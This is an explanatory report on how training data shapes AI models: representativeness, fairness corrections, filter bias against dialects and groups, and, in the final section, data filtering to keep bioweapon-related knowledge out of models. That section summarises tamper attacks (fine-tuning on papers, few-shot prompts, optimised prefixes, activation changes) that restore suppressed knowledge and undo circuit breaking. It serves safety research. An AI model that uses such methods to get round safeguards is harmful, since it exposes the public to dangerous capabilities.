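Records of training data improve safety only if someone uses them. LAION-5B is the clearest example of outsiders using such records to find a serious harm. Human Rights Watch also reported 399 links that might expose private information about children, and LAION removed the matching entries. Neither discovery depended on a datasheet. Outsiders found the material because they could search the collection, and Thiel also relied on classifier scores and image descriptions that LAION had kept. These cases are better evidence for publishing searchable data than for filling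 in documentation forms.

The clean-up also prevented some harm, because developers who use Re-LAION-5B no longer download the abuse images that LAION's partners had identified. This matters to the victims whether or not models trained on the dataset are less able to produce new abuse images.

Evidence that datasheets reduce harm is missing. The audits measured whether documentation was present and accurate, not whether well-documented datasets led to safer models. Answering a datasheet's questions early may well persuade some creators to change their plans, as Gebru and colleagues hoped, but testing this would require comparing similar projects with and without datasheets. The case for recording provenance to deal with dangerous knowledge also rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence. A developer could use good records to decide which sources to filter, but the records would not reveal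 harmful text deliberately planted in a reputable source.

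## Whether the data represents the people it affects

Developers who keep good records can count how many people from each group are in their data. Deciding whether those numbers are adequate is harder, partly because people use "representative" to mean several different things. The meaning matters because European Union law requires representative data for some AI systems.

### Three meanings of "representative"

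In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute. He wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population, as Chasalow and Levy recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021). In a miniature, each group's share of the dataset equals its share of the population. Others call a dataset representative if it has equal numbers from every group, and still others if it has enough cases from each group for the system to work reliably on that group.

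These meanings conflict. Suppose a hospital wants 10,000 photographs to train a model that detects eye disease, and 5% of its patients are in group B and the rest are in group A. Matching the patient population means collecting 500 photographs from group B, while collecting equal numbers from each group means 5,000. If the model needs at least 1,000 photographs from a group to work reliably on it, a dataset that matches the hospital's patients has only half the photographs it needs from group B.

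A sample that matches the population's proportions is useful for estimating averages, such as how common a disease is among all patients. Chasalow and Levy warn that a model trained on such a sample may still do worse on small groups. For testing, a sample with equal numbers from each group is useful because it lets developers measure each group's error rate with about the same precision.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, contrast a miniature of the population with "coverage", which means including the population's full variety, in any proportions. They also found people using "representative" with no clear meaning. For example, the creators of one dataset sampled it from Wikipedia and described it as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

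Whichever meaning developers choose, they also have to choose which groups to consider. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention an attempt to balance the images of people in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The attempt could balance only one attribute at a time, because there were too few images of some combinations, such as a particular race and gender. Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations, so 1,000 photographs of each would require 50,000.

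### How a group's error depends on its data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how many cases are enough. They model the error for group g as the sum of three terms:

error for g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the developer adds examples from group g, and the second shrinks as the developer adds examples from any group. The exponents p and q set how fast these terms shrink, while σ and τ set how much each kind of data matters. The last term, δ, remains however much data there is, for instance because the photographs don't show enough to settle the diagnosis.

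Suppose the first term is one over the square root of n_g, the second is zero, and the floor is 0.05. With 1,000 cases from the group, the error is about 0.082. With 4,000 it is about 0.066, so quadrupling the data halves the part of the error above the floor. Reducing the error to 0.055 would take 40,000 cases, and no amount of data would reduce it below 0.05.

The same illustrative numbers show how each meaning of "representative" would affect the hospital. The second term can again be left out because the total is always 10,000 photographs.

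| How the hospital chooses | Photographs from group B | Error for B | Error for A | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 500 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 6.20% |
| At least 1,000 from each group | 1,000 | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.16% |
| Lowest average error | 1,231 | 7.8% | 6.1% | 6.16% |
| Equal numbers | 5,000 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.41% |

The row for the lowest average error uses a result that Rolf and colleagues derived from their formula. A group's share of the dataset should be proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is its share of the population. With the numbers above, the exponent is 2/3, and group B gets about 12% of the photographs although it has only 5% of the patients. Because B has so few photographs, adding one reduces B's error much more than adding one from A reduces A's, and this more than makes up for B's smaller number of patients.

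So even a developer who cares only about average error should usually collect more than a proportionate share of data from small groups. This assumes σ is about the same for each group. If group B were much easier to learn than group A, its best share could be below 5%.

In the table, allocation hardly changes the average but makes a big difference to group B. Rolf and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on five datasets, including skin photographs, book reviews and census records. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from none of the data to all of it. The overall error stayed fairly flat over the middle of that range, while the errors for individual groups could change considerably. At the extremes, the overall error could rise too. For example, the skin cancer model got worse overall when patients aged 55 or over made up less than a fifth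 of its training data.

The formula is less reliable as a planning tool. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, split evenly between history and fantasy books, and used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal or proportionate sampling did. But when the new sample was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

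Adding data can make a model worse, which the formula also doesn't account for. In the skin experiments, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Rolf and colleagues tested the model on images from the other studies and measured how well it ranked malignant lesions above benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.890 when they trained it on all the images and 0.905 when they left that study out.

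### Where more data helps

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known case of an audit after which a gap in error rates between groups narrowed. It used a new set of photographs, balanced by gender and skin type, to test three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing test sets, so a system could do well on those tests while misclassifying many darker-skinned women.

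Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after the results became public. Within seven months, all three companies (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii) had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

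According to Rolf and colleagues, companies responded to the audit by collecting more data on the groups their systems had failed. The follow-up audit can't show how much of the improvement came from that data, because the companies released new versions of their systems and may have changed other things too. They also knew about the test set, since the second audit used the same photographs as the first. But the companies in the original audit did much better in the follow-up than the two that weren't, which suggests that the problem was fixable and that publicity got companies to fix it.

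In more recent work on medical images, models did not always do best on the groups with the most data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a chest X-ray model did best on patients aged 40 to 64 and worse on younger and older patients, who were less common in its training data. However, *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes X-ray models that almost always did best on Black patients, although the dataset had less than half as many of them as white patients. In another dataset, patients aged 65 or over far outnumbered others, yet none of the models did best on them.

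Neither result shows what adding data would do. Older patients' X-rays may be harder to read, for example, in which case a model could do worse on them however many the training data included. Testing this requires changing a group's share of the training data and retraining the model.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy on that group. For each way of dividing the data into two groups, they built 11 training sets of the same size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100%, and fine-tuned a model on each. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its training set included any. But a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training set had none from that source.

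The distance between groups in the model's internal representations, among cases with the same diagnosis, predicted which groups would benefit from more data. Three common explanations did not. More data did not reliably help groups that had been scarce in the model's earlier training, groups on which it had initially performed poorly, or groups in which one diagnosis was much more common than the other.

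Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. If the digits are red or green, the model learns to ignore colour, so it can handle green digits after training only on red ones. But it cannot ignore a digit's shape, so if it trains only on digits under five, it does badly on the higher ones.

This fits the formula from Rolf and colleagues. When a group's data resembles everyone else's, σ is close to zero and the training examples can come from any group. The model needs examples from the group itself if its data differs.

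Developers can measure how much an attribute, such as race, separates the images before they pay for more data. In two large chest X-ray models, Alloula and colleagues found that the angle of the X-ray and the imaging procedure separated the images more than gender or race did. Balancing the data by angle or procedure then raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

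These experiments covered only yes-or-no classification and coarse groups such as white and non-white, so a result for "non-white" patients could hide a problem for one ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues also leave the balance between languages in a language model to future work, and they warn that others could misuse their findings to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups. Even so, the experiments are good evidence against treating equal numbers as a goal in itself. For example, a hospital might waste money balancing its X-rays by race if it ignores which machines took them.

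### When the data measures the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case with wrong labels. American health systems were using a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates quoted in Responsible Data Science's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader that reprints part of the study.

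The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

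More records of Black patients would not have solved this problem, because the algorithm would have predicted their costs more accurately, and their costs really were lower. Developers who checked its accuracy against cost might have seen nothing wrong. The solution is to predict something closer to illness, such as a patient's number of chronic conditions. This still repairs the data, but by changing what it measures instead of whom it includes.

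Accurate data can also be a bad basis for decisions. Chasalow and Levy describe American life insurers in the 1880s that charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The insurers pointed to census figures showing that Black Americans died younger. Their opponents replied that death rates from the time of slavery did not have to persist, and that Black customers had a right to equal treatment regardless of death rates. Better sampling might have helped with the first objection, but not the second.

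### Correcting decisions after training

Developers who cannot collect more data can sometimes reweight the data they have, so that some examples count for more during training. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ten firefighters who took a promotion exam. Three were Hispanic and six were promoted, but only one of those six was Hispanic. If promotion were unrelated to ethnicity, 18% of the candidates would be both Hispanic and promoted (0.3 × 0.6). The real figure is 10%, so the one Hispanic candidate who was promoted gets a weight of 0.18 / 0.10 = 1.8.

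Reweighting takes little effort, but it adds no information, because the training data still contains only one promoted Hispanic candidate. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting helped most when a group had very little data, but that it helped less than having the right mix of data to begin with. For some types of model, it had almost no effect or made the results worse.

Another option is to leave the model alone and move the threshold for one group. Suppose a clinic refers everyone who scores above 60, which catches 90% of the sick people in group A but only 75% of those in group B. Lowering the threshold to 50 for group B might catch 90% there as well. It would also increase false alarms, perhaps from 10% to 20% of the healthy people in group B.

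Hardt, Price and Srebro worked out the theory of such corrections in 2016. Equal opportunity means catching the same share of sick people in every group. Equalised odds is stricter, because it also requires the same rate of false alarms in every group. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that the three researchers showed how to meet either condition by changing how the scores are used, without retraining the model. Meeting equalised odds can require making some decisions at random.

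Many researchers assumed that such a simple method could be beaten, and they published hundreds of papers on alternatives. These alternatives either altered the data before training or added fairness constraints to the training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this assumption by training 11,000 models on six datasets. Most of the data came from a US census survey, and the tasks included predicting people's income, employment and health insurance.

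Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage in two ways. Those comparisons often required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly, while allowing the alternatives to do so only roughly. They also applied the methods to different underlying models, so a method could win because its underlying model was more accurate. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-constrained model and chose new thresholds that maximised accuracy and ignored fairness. They call this "unprocessing", and it let them compare the quality of the models' underlying scores.

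They then took the single most accurate model for each dataset and set thresholds for each group. This matched or beat all the other models at every level of inequality between the groups. It also takes little compute, whereas one of the rival methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

This is strong evidence that developers with a good model and a fixed dataset should try adjusting thresholds first. But when Das, Uddin and colleagues examined 204 software projects that used fairness tools, they found that developers most often added constraints during training (*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, 2025). They also point out that corrections after training are useful when a company has no access to the training data, as is common when it uses someone else's model.

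However, Cruz and Hardt did not compare thresholds with collecting more data. The data methods they tested only transformed existing records. Those records were tabular, rather than images or text, and plentiful, with 600,000 to 2.3 million rows in each of the main datasets. Cruz and Hardt explain their result with a theorem that thresholds are close to the best possible correction if the model's scores are close to the best possible predictions. The theorem therefore does not cover a model trained on too few people from a group to score them well.

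### Objections to separate thresholds

Using a separate threshold for each group requires data on which group a person belongs to at the time of the decision. A hospital may not record patients' ethnicity, and some patients may not want to give it. The systems in *Gender Shades* couldn't use a separate threshold for women, because they would need a person's gender before predicting it. A developer who balances the training data needs to know people's groups only while building and testing the system.

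Separate thresholds can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Collecting more data on a group for which a hiring model performs poorly does not involve different cutoffs.

Another objection is that equalising error rates can make decisions worse for some people without improving them for anyone else. If the model's scores are less informative for group B than for group A, no threshold will give B both the detection rate and the false alarm rate that A has. Equalised odds then requires making decisions for A less accurate, for instance by ignoring some patients' scores and deciding at random. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that strict equality may hold every group but one below its best accuracy, and they suggest allowing a small difference.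 In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points made random decisions unnecessary.

A positive result can also be less reliable in one group than in another, even when the test's error rates are the same in both. Suppose a test catches 90% of sick people and gives false alarms to 10% of healthy people in both groups, but the disease affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B. Then 69% of the positive results in group A are correct, compared with 32% in group B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proposes to resolve this conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable results by changing the stakes of the decision, which a clinic or a lender may not be able to do.

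Finally, thresholds depend on the same labels as the model. If the developers of the health algorithm had equalised its error rates for predicting high costs, it would still have overlooked Black patients who were ill but had cost little. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make a similar point about loans in an article in the Responsible Data Science reader. A lender can satisfy equal opportunity by approving the same share of people who would repay among disabled and non-disabled applicants. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and equal opportunity does not account for that.

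When the training data includes too few people from a group, collecting more data avoids most of these problems, because it can improve the scores for that group without making anyone else's worse. But it is slower than moving a threshold, and Rolf and colleagues warn that it can subject small groups to extra surveillance or bypass their consent. The additional data would often have to come from the people the system already serves worst.

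## Whose writing and images filters remove

A developer can collect enough data from a group and then lose much of it in filtering. Filters meant to remove offensive or badly written pages also remove harmless ones, and they remove more harmless pages from some groups than from others.

### Word blocklists

Google trained its T5 model on C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019. C4's creators deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene words, originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean.

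In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the blocklist to see what the list had removed. It had removed 30 million of 395 million pages but about a fifth of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. When they sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of removed pages checked by hand, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The rest were the kind of page the list was meant to remove.

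Dodge and colleagues also used software that estimates a text's dialect from its words. By this measure, the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. It removed 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English. The researchers recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

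### Classifiers that look for quality

Many developers also use a classifier to select pages that resemble writing they consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values went with a rise of one percentage point, and all the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. The classifier also gave unreliable news sites the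 same scores as reliable ones.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. The researchers used the jobs and locations stated on these pages instead of guessing them from writing style. Several quality classifiers gave high scores to news sites and low scores to the sites of home inspectors and estate agents. One filter, meant only to detect English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as from Northern Europe, partly because some pages mixed English with another language.

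Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and a country's scores were not significantly linked to its economic output. These results do not fit the idea that filters benefit the powerful. Lucy and colleagues did not measure race or gender. Their results suggest that quality classifiers mostly select pages by topic, and that some people's writing is removed because of what it is about.

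Newer classifiers rate pages for educational value. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model scored sample pages from 0 to 5, and a small model learned to predict those scores so that grading the rest would take less computation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. With the usual cutoff of 3, three such classifiers each accepted an extra 5% to 7% of the pages after rewriting. A page's style alone can therefore determine whether a model is trained on it.

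### Toxicity scores

Toxicity classifiers learn from text people labelled as offensive or harmless, so they reproduce the labellers' mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American Language as offensive. Labellers who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

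Slang causes similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) collected 3,405 examples of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. The toxicity classifier that Ai2 used for its Dolma training data flagged 7.8% of them, and another classifier, HateBERT, flagged 31.2%. Some false alarms involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, but others involved expressions with no slur, such as "throw shade".

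In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted mentions of people with Wikidata entries in recent web pages. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Toxicity classifiers removed far fewer mentions, but again more of the women's than the men's. Part of this gap came from removing pornography, as pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women.

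The same study tested whether a quality filter also removes toxic text. A classifier trained to prefer Wikipedia kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 85% of all sentences. Some developers nevertheless rely on quality filters to remove toxic text. According to *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, the model's developers skipped their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu because they considered that data already filtered. An educational classifier may remove more toxic text than one based on Wikipedia, but developers should check this before skipping a toxicity filter.

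### African American Language in current training data

In *Data Caricatures*, the most detailed study of one dialect, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training data for African American Language, using the same dialect software as Dodge and colleagues. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the collections meant for general training. The highest share was in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering. In FineWeb-Edu the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

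Much of this text was not authentic. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from versions of C4 with and without its blocklist. Of the texts with features of the dialect in the filtered version, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by native speakers. Many of these looked machine-generated, and others were posts by companies imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents that the software had identified in C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a chatbot.

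Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automated filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores, on average, to documents in African American Language than to those in White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. This is some evidence against the prediction in the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that filters based on Wikipedia will preserve mainly Standard American English.

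But the dialect software is a weak point in this test. The test used only documents that the software rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. In C4, the annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of these documents. Many of the software's mistakes were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so rejecting them may sometimes have been correct. The same doubt applies to the 42% removal rate that Dodge and colleagues reported.

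In a second test of text in the dialect, most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

These studies measured what filters remove, not how the removals affect a finished model. Veloso and colleagues provide some evidence of the effect on models, finding that small models trained on mixes with Common Crawl data generally predicted queer slang better than those trained on mixes with FineWeb, a more processed collection. However, the mixes also differed in other ways.

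### DALL·E 2

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, released in 2022, is the clearest case of a developer finding that a safety filter had changed how a model treated a group, and then correcting the change. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant losing many good ones. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's rules.

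To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. When prompted with "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original pictures showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might themselves be biased. Caption counts confirmed the shift, as filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

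OpenAI could not put the sexual images back, so it gave more weight to some of the images that remained:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets.
2. It trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability, p, that an image came from the unfiltered set.
3. It gave each remaining image a weight of p / (1 − p). An image with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, because images like it are four times as common in the unfiltered data.
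4. During training, it multiplied each image's loss (the error that the model learns to reduce) by this weight, which has much the same effect as showing the image that many times.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, so dogs fall from half of the data to a third. A classifier that can only tell cats from dogs then gives each dog picture a probability of 0.6 of coming from the unfiltered data, which translates to a weight of 1.5. Each cat picture gets a weight of 0.75. With these weights, the dogs and the cats each count as 37.5 pictures in total, which restores the original balance.

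The classifier has to be simple for this to work. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every remaining image the same weight, because all of them had passed the filter, and the weighting would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a classifier that could recognise only broad categories.

After reweighting, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the original data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. The gap between them shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples found earlier. But these percentages only describe captions, not the images the model generated. The method also aimed only to restore the original data's balance, and the unfiltered model already showed more male than female chief executives.

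### Why developers cannot just filter less

Some of the text these filters remove is harmful to the groups concerned, so a developer who keeps everything that mentions a group also keeps the abuse directed at it. C4's blocklist reduced the share of texts in African American Language that annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce, although the annotators agreed little or not at all on these questions.

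Veloso and colleagues found weak evidence of this conflict across 25 training mixes. The models that predicted queer slang best also tended to show more bias against queer people, though the correlation was weak enough to be chance. If the correlation is real, one possible reason is that outsiders or hostile writers produced much of the web text containing the slang.

OpenAI justified its strict filters by arguing that developers can teach a model new things later more easily than they can remove what it has already learned. This argument is strong for material with little legitimate use but weaker for a group's ordinary language, because someone has to notice what is missing and find good examples of it before they can add it back.

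### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to audit removals by group before training. OpenAI's caption counts took only a few minutes. Yet in a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to address how filters affect minorities. One exception was Dolma, whose creators checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. The groups are hard to identify, mainly because web pages rarely include information about who wrote them and software for identifying dialects makes many mistakes. Developers can partly reduce this problem by testing filters on text of known origin, such as transcripts of recorded conversations.

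An audit may show that the filter is too broad. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its general filters for sexual and violent images for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. An early version then showed mostly people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI also had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to ask for more varied people. OpenAI can adjust the rewriting without retraining the image model, but the rewriting sometimes added people to scenes where the user had asked for none.

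Reweighting works if enough good examples survive the filter. It would do little for African American Language in FineWeb-Edu, where raising the dialect's share to 1% would mean counting each document about 1,100 times. Such repetition encourages memorisation. OpenAI found that its image models sometimes copied training pictures that had many near-duplicates in the data. Removing near-duplicates can also affect groups unequally. *FairDeDup* (2024) describes a method that accounts for groups and reduces the resulting gender disparity without hurting performance.

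When too little text survives filtering, developers have to replace what they removed. Veloso and colleagues trained a small model further on their slang examples, some of which 33 volunteers had also checked, and its measured bias fell against every queer community in the test. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one test of bias. Rewriting rejected pages in the style of Wikipedia would get more of them through a quality filter but would also erase the dialect. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language without involving its speakers could invade their privacy or reinforce caricatures. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English, so developers may want a model to understand the dialect without imitating it.

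Community review can help developers choose the replacements and correct toxicity labels, but members of a group often disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed. Agreement within the three groups was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, and the posts gave little context. Even so, whether a community approves a filter may depend on which few members the developer asks.

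## Removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge

For years there was little public evidence on whether removing documents from training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. Several leading companies said they filtered their pretraining data for harmful material, but none explained in detail what they had removed or what difference it made. In August 2025, two groups published experiments that measured the effect.

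O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran the more detailed study. As a stand-in for instructions for making weapons, they used the biology part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark). Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. One question is which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. WMDP also includes 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects, which served as the forget domain, and 66,360 papers on general biology.

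### How the filter works

The filter starts with a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, extracted specialised terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers and then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that appeared mostly in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including ordinary ones such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells".

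A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data, as did 91.58% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents and 90.64% of the midtraining documents. Searching for words takes so little compute that the filter can check every document.

A small classifier can then give each document flagged by the blocklist a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. Because dangerous knowledge may also appear outside scientific papers, the researchers also trained the classifier on papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and on web pages that Llama had labelled.

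O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To make up for the removed text, they repeated a little of the remaining pretraining text for the filtered models. In midtraining, the weak filter replaced removed documents with ones that contained blocklist terms but that the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Since only the data differed, any large difference between the models should be due to the filtering.

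Using both stages throughout would add 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went on generating examples for the classifier. These figures count only calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Filtering took a larger share of GPU time, occupying 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or nearly a fifth of the GPU hours needed to train one model. But a developer can reuse the filtered data for many models, and the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model.

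### Scores before any tampering

A model can easily score above chance on WMDP without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also used a "cloze" version of the test, in which the model never sees the four options side by side. Instead, they measured the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and counted the most likely one as its choice.

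| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters brought the cloze score close to chance, but the filtered models still did clearly better than chance on multiple choice, which may partly reflect skill at taking tests. Practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about 2 points each, so the filtered models were not simply less used to the format.

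The weak filter's higher general score came almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is safer to conclude that the filter did no harm than that it helped. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, by 1.7 points.

Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, was about as good as filtering at this stage. It lowered the multiple-choice score more, while filtering lowered the cloze score more. Circuit breaking also held up better when an attacker put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, but filtering did better, on average, against prompts that began with a string optimised to draw out correct answers. On these results, a company that keeps its model on its own servers has little reason to prefer filtering, since circuit breaking does not require training a new model.

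### Resistance to further training

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers, as someone who had downloaded the weights could do. They made two passes through the papers, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because WMDP includes questions drawn from the same papers.

The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a little of this training. The filtered models improved too, but O'Brien and colleagues found that they still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered model at the end. In most earlier studies, researchers could undo safeguards within a few hundred steps.

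Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, even though the text contained no relevant biology. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This is good evidence that fixes applied after training suppress knowledge without removing it.

Filtering did not perform best in every tampering test. When the researchers directly altered the models' internal activity, a version of circuit breaking with extra training against such attacks did better than filtering on the multiple-choice test but worse on the cloze version.

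O'Brien and colleagues call their models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust because they expect that enough good data would restore the knowledge. The attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They hope that finding suitable text will be harder than running the fine-tuning.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the model better than either method alone against example questions in the prompt and direct changes to its internal activity. Circuit breaking also made the model worse at using biological information supplied in the prompt, while filtering alone does not stop a model from using such information. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant document.

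### Using the removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping this would make it even harder to teach the model the truth later. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, and mixed the results into the midtraining data. One version changed numbers and names but would still look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with a jumble of high-school cell biology.

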